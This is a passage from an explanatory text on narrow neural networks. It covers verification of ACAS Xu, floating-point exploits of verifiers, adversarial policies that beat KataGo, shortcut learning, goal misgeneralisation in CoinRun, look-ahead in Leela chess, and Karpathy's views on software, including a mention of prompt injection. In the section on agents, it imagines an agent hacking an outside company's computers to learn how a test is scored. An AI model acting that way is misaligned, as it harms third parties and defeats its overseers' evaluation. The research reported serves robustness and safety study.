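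The refuted property covered cases where a drone had plenty of vertical separation and its previous advice was "weak left". The network should have repeated that advice or output "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown this disagreement between the network and the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

The remaining property was specified incorrectly. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which the engineers investigated and decided was acceptable. A proof shows only that a network meets the requirement as written, and that requirement may be wrong. A proof that a network gives the intended advice also doesn't show that aircraft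 following the advice will miss each other. Katz and colleagues leave that to other methods, which would have to model how the aircraft move.

Having a single task made these proofs possible. All five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "close, straight ahead and approaching" in a few inequalities, and the old table gave the right advice. Nobody has a list of inequalities that picks out all the images of a seven. For the digit reader, the usual substitute is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from a given image x by more than δ. This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for the neighbourhood of one image. Even if the postal service proved it for all 10,000 of its test images, it would have no guarantee for a new barred seven outside those neighbourhoods.

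### Rounding errors and larger networks

A proof about real numbers may not hold on a computer because of rounding. Rounding also made a language model give different answers at temperature zero, but it matters more for a proof, because a single exception makes a claim about every input false.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find exceptions to a verifier's guarantees. They trained image networks to resist small changes to their inputs and checked the networks with a verifier called MIPVerify. They took an image for which the verifier had certified the network and gradually darkened it until the verifier could only just certify the network. The darkened image's neighbourhood contained a second image on which the right answer led by a tiny margin. They made random changes of at most two ten-millionths per pixel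 to this second image until rounding errors in the real network exceeded the margin and changed the answer.

Images like this will always exist. As the image darkens, the smallest margin in its neighbourhood changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some brightness it must be positive but smaller than any rounding error. The flipped image also depends on the software, because each implementation rounds differently. Jia and Rinard attacked five ways of computing the same layers on ordinary processors and graphics chips, and each needed its own search.

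This matters less for the digit reader than it may seem, because the images are artificial and so close to the edge of what the verifier will certify that a slightly darker version would have failed anyway. The problem is worse when an attacker can also supply the network. Jia and Rinard built networks whose weights caused another verifier, CROWN, to give wrong results, so a company that accepted outside networks because they had passed CROWN could install a bad one. They argue that verifiers should account for every rounding error in both the network and the verifier itself, or that engineers should use networks that calculate with whole numbers.

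The aircraft proofs have this weakness too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools were tested on 3,618 problems under time limits. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, in an image classifier called VGGNet16. The ACAS Xu networks are still included and are now among the smaller ones.

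That upper figure is the size of the largest network the organisers asked about, and it overstates what the tools can prove. A tool earns ten points for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and none if it runs out of time. Finding a counterexample can be much easier than proving that there are none. The difficulty of a proof also depends as much on the size of the input set as on the size of the network. A small neighbourhood around one image may leave only a few neurons undecided, even in a very large network. Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove a property of one 13,000-parameter network, because the property covered intruders at distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and a wide range of speeds.

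The contest's rules also show how much care people need to take with a verifier's results. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that met the input limits only approximately, because under the old rule one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. A tool now earns points for a valid counterexample whose effect on the output is within a ten-thousandth of the limit, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network.

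Even a network with 138 million parameters is only half the size of the Google translation network that Drexler discussed, and less than a fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the off-topic tests. A bigger obstacle to proofs about a chatbot is that someone would first have to define, in terms of its input and output tokens, which requests the proof should cover and which answers are acceptable.

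### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, it is much stronger than any human.

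Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a Go program trained against itself has serious weaknesses. Such a program seems a good candidate for having none, because Go has fixed rules, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the program has always trained against an opponent trying to beat it.

The researchers trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, which it could do for any position, but it had no access to the weights. To give it a chance early on, the researchers started it against weak versions of KataGo from early in training and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Freezing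 KataGo made this easier because its errors were repeatable, which helps an attacker find a pattern in them just as it helps an engineer.

The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

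They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

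The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying its games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

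KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the trick was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the old adversary with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

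Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of the special training. They also trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the share of games won by the strongest ring-based attack that they or Wang and colleagues report at each level of search. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

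| Version of KataGo | Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | none | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | training on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | more, with new attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
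| Researchers' own | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Researchers' own | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defences because the attackers had different amounts of training, so a version that looks safer may only have faced a weaker attack. But all the versions lost far too often to opponents that play Go badly.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then forbid KataGo from capturing back. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Training the attack took only 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

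The defences did help. After nine rounds of training, the program beat every earlier adversary nearly every time, as long as it had enough search. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, won 81 per cent of games when the program had 512 visits but only 4 per cent when it had 4,096. In those nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect it against all of them. But a ring can have many sizes and shapes, with many arrangements of stones inside it. A person who has seen the trick once can recognise the variations, whereas KataGo had to learn them more or less separately.

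Go programs may be unusually easy to attack, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but a network from a very different field had a similar weakness. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a decoder is a program that uses a pattern of measurements to work out which error has occurred. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacking program fooled a neural decoder in 91.2 per cent of attempts. After the researchers retrained the decoder on such attacks, the same attacker succeeded in only 16.2 per cent of attempts, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. When they trained a new attacker, it exploited a different measurement.

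Both groups of Go researchers suggest a more ambitious defence, which is to train against a varied group of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of two such methods, league training and PSRO, on a two-player task. They generally produced programs that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. Still, an attacker trained against each finished program eventually won more than half the time. An attacker could not exploit optimal play in a two-player game of this kind, so none of the methods had come close to it.

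### Equal test error, different behaviour

A network can fail on inputs outside its test set even when nobody is attacking it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the examples, and many different sets of weights give a low loss. Researchers call a task underspecified when networks that perform equally well on the training and test data behave differently on other inputs.

Suppose a network reads two features of an envelope: a, which measures the shape of the digit, and b, which measures a faint mark left by the scanner. In every training and test image, a and b happen to be equal. The network computes

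f = w·a + (1 − w)·b

When a = b, f = a for any value of w. A network with w = 1 uses only the digit and one with w = 0 uses only the scanner mark, but both have the same loss and the same test error. Gradient descent may reach either solution or a value of w in between, depending on its random starting point. When the postal service buys a new scanner, the network that uses the digit still works, but the one that uses the scanner mark fails.

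In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found this in realistic networks. They trained the same image classifier repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, which use deliberately altered inputs such as pixelated images. An engineer who picked a network by its test error would in effect have picked its behavior on such images at random.

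Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a clue, like the scanner mark, that goes along with the right answer in the data but has no lasting connection with it. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from different American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital outside their training data. They also found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This was a useful clue because about a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another.

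A network can rank most pairs of patients correctly using such a clue alone. Suppose 340 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 10 of 1,000 from hospital B. A network ignores the lungs and gives one score to every X-ray from A and a lower score to every X-ray from B. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the chance that the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B is (340/350) × (990/1,650), or about 58 per cent. The network ranks these pairs correctly. In another 41 per cent of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score, so a coin toss ranks half of them correctly. The total is about 79 per cent. In a third hospital, where every X-ray gets the same score, the figure falls to 50 per cent.

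KataGo's weakness on rings might also come from a shortcut. Its developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned to judge whether a group of stones was safe by looking at small areas, which works for ordinary groups but not for a large ring. But the vision transformer, which doesn't work through small areas in the same way, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same weakness and rarely exploits it, so the games contain little that would distinguish a sound rule for judging groups from one that fails on rings.

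### Would broader training help?

Broader data can remove a shortcut by breaking the coincidence behind it. If the X-rays came from 200 hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia, knowing the hospital would hardly help, and a network would have to use something else. But more data can also introduce a shortcut. In the calculation above, the clue exists only because the data combines two hospitals, and a network trained on hospital A alone would have gained nothing from recognising it. Extra examples remove a shortcut only if they separate the clue from the answer, and the engineers of a single-task network can collect such examples just as the developers of a general-purpose model can.

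There is less reason to expect breadth to help against deliberate attacks. Tseng and colleagues point out that large language models also fail badly on adversarial inputs, and they chose Go partly because it should be easier to defend. KataGo's average play is far above human level, its opponents have few options, and learning to resist attacks needn't make it worse at ordinary games. A chatbot has none of these advantages, and an attacker can type anything. This comparison is indirect, because none of these studies trained a narrow and a broad network for the same job and attacked both. KataGo lost to attacks less often when it searched more, so a model that uses extra computation to check its reasoning before answering might also benefit. But KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits.

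The narrow task made these failures easier to find and measure. A game of Go has a winner, so an adversary could practise over a huge number of games without anyone having to judge the results, and the KataGo team could check within weeks whether a repair had worked against the old attack. The narrow task also let engineers write down what they wanted from ACAS Xu and prove that it met some of those requirements. Both advantages come from the task rather than the training. KataGo's training rewarded it for beating copies of itself and could not favour a rule that also worked on rings. An engineer who needs a worst-case guarantee has to prove it separately or put ordinary code around the network to catch bad outputs. The narrow task does limit the possible outputs, since KataGo can only choose a Go move even when it is losing to an amateur's trick.

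## Why training for one function limits what a network can do

KataGo's outputs are all about Go, such as moves and estimates of who will win, because its programmers gave it no other kind of output. Drexler argues that training for one task also limits what a network can do internally. He compares networks with vehicles such as a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because designing it for speed means leaving out what it would need for that job. Similarly, he writes, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path.

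His argument has three premises:

- When developers optimise a network for a task and count the resources it uses as a cost, abilities that the task doesn't need will disappear.
- Information that is missing from both the training data and the inputs can't appear in the outputs.
- When the objective is limited in space, time and scope, remote effects have no value, so optimisation doesn't aim for them.

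Drexler concludes that abilities far from a network's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". If he is right, engineers can know a lot about what a network can't do without understanding its weights, which he thinks may well stay opaque. He offers this as one of several possible safety controls and leaves open whether any of them would be sufficient.

The premises give partly separate reasons for the conclusion, so it can hold for some networks even where one premise is false. A network might lack an ability because keeping it took too many resources, or because the network never had the information for it.

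### What an unused ability costs

Suppose training minimises

L(θ) + λC(θ)

where L is the loss on the task, C is the cost of the resources the network uses, and λ sets how heavily that cost counts. An ability that lowers the loss by ΔL and raises the cost by ΔC is worth having only if ΔL > λΔC. An ability with no bearing on the task has ΔL = 0, so any cost at all is enough to rule it out. Drexler points out that developers can choose the weight on computing costs for this purpose. It needn't reflect the real price of computing, and a high value would squeeze out planning and modelling that the task doesn't call for.

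However, spare capacity often requires no extra computation. Once engineers have fixed the size of the digit reader, it does the same number of multiplications for every image, and an inactive neuron takes as long to compute as an active one. Then ΔC = 0, so the formula doesn't explain why the network would lose an ability it doesn't need.

The digit reader can't plan routes simply because it started with random weights and trained only on digits. Spare neurons leave room for a second ability, but nothing in the training would build one. The resources an ability uses matter more when someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one job, because the model already has other abilities and would keep them unless something in the training removed them.

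A very small network shows the effect of penalising a network's use of resources. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap round to 0 at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training.

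Over the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network memorised the answers but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. Over the next 8,000, it built a general method for adding, although its test results barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The researchers attribute the fading to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. It works roughly like adding a penalty C = Σθ², the sum of the squared weights. The general method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers, so once it worked, the memorised answers only added to the penalty. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never switched to the general method.

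This fits Drexler's first premise well, including the part about penalizing resource use. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about abilities unrelated to the task, because the ability that disappeared was a second way of doing the same task.

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the general method operates. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a circle. To add 100 and 20, turn through 100/113 of the circle and then another 20/113. This makes one full turn and 7/113 of another, so the answer is 7. The network stores each number's position as a sine and a cosine, and combines two positions using an identity from school trigonometry:

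cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the sequence goes round the circle. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single value of k, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.998. The network adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each value gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the correct answer has clearly the highest total.

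Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that doesn't carry these frequencies, the loss was 5.27, worse than the ln 113 ≈ 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. So the rest of the network's activity contributed nothing useful to its answers. This is about as close as anyone has come to checking that a network does one thing and nothing else. The check took a great deal of manual work on a tiny network, and they warn that larger models use more mechanisms to do harder tasks.

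*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the use of these waves as specific to modular addition, which supports the idea that a network's methods fit its task. But the task doesn't determine which method a network learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research that found two methods in networks trained on modular addition, the "Clock" and the less familiar "Pizza". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a single network can contain several methods working in parallel. Which methods a network uses hardly matters for modular addition, because an engineer can check all 12,769 answers. On a larger task, two methods that agree on every test example might give different answers on other inputs.

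### Red cars and blue cars

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the best and most easily found methods for solving the problems we want solved also tend to solve problems we would rather leave unsolved. For example, he says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method for driving red cars will also work on blue cars. An engineer could add a camera that switches the system off when it detects blue paint, but the system would still have the ability to drive blue cars.

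The addition network was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible questions. At first it memorised those answers and could answer only the training questions, but it later learned to answer the other 70 per cent as well. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers because one rule covering every question took smaller weights than a list of 3,800 answers. A penalty on resource use can therefore broaden a network's ability within its trained task as well as remove abilities outside it.

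Still, the addition network didn't learn to translate French, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think it would. He and Drexler chose examples at opposite extremes. Theorem-proving has almost nothing in common with recognising objects, while driving a blue car is the same job as driving a red one. Many of the abilities people worry about are closer to the car example, because they use the same skill the network was trained for. For example, a network that predicts which molecules are toxic, so that chemists can avoid them, could just as easily rank molecules for a poisoner.

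Yudkowsky also argues that some tasks require a system to generalize far beyond its training examples. His example is building nanotechnology, where running a million failed attempts as training would be too expensive, so the system would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere. If he is right, Drexler's argument is weakest for the most ambitious tasks, because a system that could do them would have skills useful well beyond those tasks.

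He also complains that limited systems don't stop anyone else from building dangerous ones. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and remarks that a sponge is very safe too. He objects to relying on weak systems, but accepts that a system can be too limited to be dangerous.

### What a network can work out

However widely a method applies, it needs information to work on. Drexler's second premise has a precise form in information theory. Let D be everything that went into building the network, including its training data, let x be its input and y its output, and let F be a fact about the world. Then

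I(F; y) ≤ I(F; D, x)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Calculation can rearrange information about a fact, but it can't create any. If 60,000 pictures of digits reveal nothing about the population of Lyon, then neither does any network trained on them.

It is hard to know what a network can learn from its data. The networks in the pneumonia research could also tell which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. A network may even be able to infer facts that nobody included in the data. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, yet Yudkowsky notes that it passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. Nanda and colleagues cite research showing that it also reinvented human opening theory in chess. It could do this because the rules of chess determine which openings are good. But it could not have learned what people call those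 openings, such as the Sicilian Defence, because the names don't follow from the rules.

Drexler accepts that inference can blur the limits of what a network knows, but he maintains that the limits exist. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics alone, without any language. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit but thinks it is very high. Each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but 30 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a billion. A single image of a digit takes up 6,272 bits. Counting bits therefore gives little reassurance about how much a network could infer, and it matters more whether the data has any connection with the fact in question.

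The premise therefore rules out much less in a general-purpose model. Internet text relates in some way to almost everything people know, including how developers build and test AI systems. The same is largely true of a translation network trained on similarly broad text. The digit reader and AlphaZero are easier cases because their training data came from a small, well-understood part of the world.

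Drexler suggests that engineers can check whether an opaque network contains a particular kind of information by training a second network to extract it from the first network's internal numbers. If the second network fails, he says, the information probably isn't there, unless the first network actively disguises what it stores. Researchers call these second networks probes and have used them to look for planning in a chess program.

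### Planning inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like KataGo, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network gives a probability for each legal move, and it plays very well even without the search. It might use rules of thumb about the current position, or it might have learned to consider future moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's network. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

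The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with a piece missing. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If the right move became much less likely, the original numbers for that square must have held information the network needed.

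The square where the player's next piece would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the average reduction was 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

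The other evidence supported the same conclusion. The researchers found one component that often passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero would have reduced a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe could also predict with 92 per cent accuracy where the player's next piece would land, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

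The network looks ahead although nobody programmed it to, so a developer can't assume that a network trained for one simple task only reacts to its current input. This is still compatible with Drexler's argument, because look-ahead helps the network choose good moves, which justifies the resources it uses. The parts that Jenner and colleagues identified are also closely tied to chess. Of the network's 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, 78 follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the network could use the same parts to plan a delivery route.

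Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the exact method, and they chose puzzles where look-ahead seemed likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, although this varies widely with the position. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes another single-game network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On a large 40-by-40 level, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed to solve the level.

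A chess network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the numbers from each of Leela's layers through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a different one. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working normally.

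In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, the solution involved giving up material, and the final layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected 519 wrong answers but introduced 129 new errors.

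Someone who tested only the network's moves would conclude that it couldn't find these solutions. So failing to produce an output is weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, and a claim that an ability is "reliably absent" needs to be based on what the network had the chance to learn. In this example, the ability that seemed to be missing was still part of playing chess.

### Learning the wrong goal

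The training objective did not cause the network to lose the chess solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight on the right move. The network had apparently learned a preference for safe play that helped it in ordinary games but hurt it in these positions.

The same kind of mismatch can affect the goal a network seems to pursue, which is a problem for Drexler's third premise. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random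 places, the networks still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In their example, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first.

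Simple scores can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin moved. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time, and the small difference may only reflect the trained network's skill at staying alive rather than any tendency to aim for the coin.

The network might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and continued right every time. However, the part of the system that estimated future reward during training gave its highest estimates just before the character passed the wall, so the same training had produced different errors in two parts of one system.

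In another game, the researchers rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which needed a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

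Engineers can often fix a problem like this once they know about it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. Other cases needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

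These tasks were about as limited as a task can be, and the rewards were correct. Drexler's premise is therefore true of the reward but not necessarily of the goal a network learns. His proposal to penalize unwanted side effects has the same weakness, because a network learns to avoid only the side effects that came up in training.

Even so, none of these networks learned a goal about the world outside its game. They lacked the information, since their inputs were pictures of the game, and the means, since they could only move a character. In a single-task network, these limits on inputs and actions account for much of the restriction that Drexler attributes to the objective. Langosco and colleagues are more worried about advanced AI systems, which might seek power or deceive people in pursuit of a wrong goal. They don't claim to have shown such behavior, or to have found a network that searches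 internally for ways to reach a goal.

### Agents with broad abilities and tools

General-purpose agents can have both the information and the means to act outside their assigned task. Suppose a developer gives an agent internet access and tests how well it can break into a set of practice computers. The agent might also break into an outside company's computers to find out how the developer scores the test.

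Under a limited objective such as doing well on a test, an outside company's computers have no value in themselves, but breaking into them can still help get a better score. Drexler's premise covers only their lack of value as an end, not their usefulness as a means, unless developers also penalize side effects. Leela's network can't improve its results this way, because no move on a chessboard affects anything outside the game.

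The agent's general abilities would let it recognise that another company's computers might be useful and work out how to get in, and its tools would let it act on this. Without tools, the same model could write a plan for the attack, but a person would have to carry it out. The digit reader would not attack anyone even if it had the same tools, because it would still only produce ten probabilities.

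A model's tools are much easier to change than its abilities. A programmer can disconnect a general-purpose model from the internet in a minute, and reconnect it just as quickly, without changing what it has learned about breaking into computers. Connecting the digit reader to new tools doesn't give it that ability. Even when it controls a mail-sorting machine, its engineers can list in advance the ten places it might send a letter.

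## How programmers treat a trained network as a software component

The rest of the postal service's program uses the digit reader through a single function call, which takes an image and returns a digit. The programmer who writes that call doesn't need to know whether the function contains weights or hand-written rules. Programmers have used other people's code this way for decades, because a good function comes with a contract that states which inputs it requires and what is guaranteed about its outputs. A network can be called like any other function, but programmers can guarantee much less about its outputs than about those of ordinary code.

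### Training as compiling

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, proposed in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, that programmers think of neural networks as a new kind of code. In ordinary software, which he calls Software 1.0, a person writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. In Software 2.0, the source code is the dataset together with the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. Training compiles this source code into the binary, which is the network's final weights.

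Programmers rarely repair a binary by hand, and likewise nobody would correct the digit reader by editing its 79,510 numbers. An engineer who wants it to read barred sevens adds labelled images of them and retrains it. Karpathy expected programming teams to split into people who collect and clean data and a smaller group who maintain the training code. He thought this way of working would spread to any task where people can easily test a program's behaviour but struggle to write down the steps.

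Two of the advantages he lists, constant running time and constant memory use, make a network more predictable than much ordinary code. The digit reader does 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 multiplications for every image, whatever the image shows. It can't get stuck in a loop, and its memory use doesn't grow as it runs. An ordinary program may take a different path for each input, so its slowest case can be hard to find. A network's speed is also easy to adjust. If an engineer retrains the digit reader with 50 neurons instead of 100, it needs exactly half as many multiplications and will probably make a few more errors.

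These advantages apply to one pass through a network. A language model makes one pass for each token in its answer, so its running time also depends on the answer's length.

Karpathy also warned that networks can "silently fail". When ordinary code receives input it can't handle, it often stops with an error message, but the digit reader returns ten probabilities for the coffee stain and the program carries on. Karpathy's example is a network that picks up a bias from its training data, which is hard to notice when there are millions of examples. He expected programmers in many fields to face a choice between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one they don't.

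### Prompts as programs

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk given mainly to students, Karpathy (2025) added a third kind of software, which he calls Software 3.0. He described earlier networks as "fixed function computers" that, for example, turn an image into a category. People can program a large language model, however, and the program is a prompt in plain English. To sort reviews into positive and negative, a programmer can now write rules in Python, train a network on labelled reviews, or ask a language model.

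Karpathy thinks programmers should be fluent in ordinary code, purpose-trained networks and prompts, because each has slightly different strengths. At Tesla, he watched networks replace C++ code for tasks such as combining images from several cameras and from different moments. Wang (2025) reports in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* that Karpathy now sees prompts replacing both ordinary code and purpose-trained networks.

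A prompt makes a component much quicker to change, since a programmer can give it a new job without collecting data or training anything. But the component receives its instructions and its data through the same input. A review could contain a sentence telling the model to mark the review as positive, and the model might do so. Karpathy mentions this weakness, known as prompt injection. An attacker can make the digit reader misread a 3 as an 8, but no image can give it a different job.

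Wang also records Karpathy's slogan that a "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In programming, "any" is true if at least one case passes, and "all" only if every case does. Karpathy's example was a ride he took in a prototype self-driving car in 2014. Nobody had to intervene, and he thought self-driving had arrived, but a great deal of work remained.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a later post in which Karpathy argues that the best guide to which tasks a network can learn to do well is whether a computer can verify the results. Karpathy asks whether the network can start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for good ones. Chess meets these conditions, and so does shrinking a computer program, because a computer can measure the size of a file.

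### What a network can promise

Under its contract, a sorting function must take a list of items it can compare, such as numbers, and return the same items in ascending order. The contract covers every such list, including those nobody has tested, so another programmer can rely on the function without reading its code.

The postal service could write a contract for the digit reader too:

- **Input:** a 28-by-28 greyscale image of one handwritten digit, from mail similar to the test images.
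- **Output:** ten probabilities that add up to one, with the highest on the right digit for about 98.5 per cent of such images.

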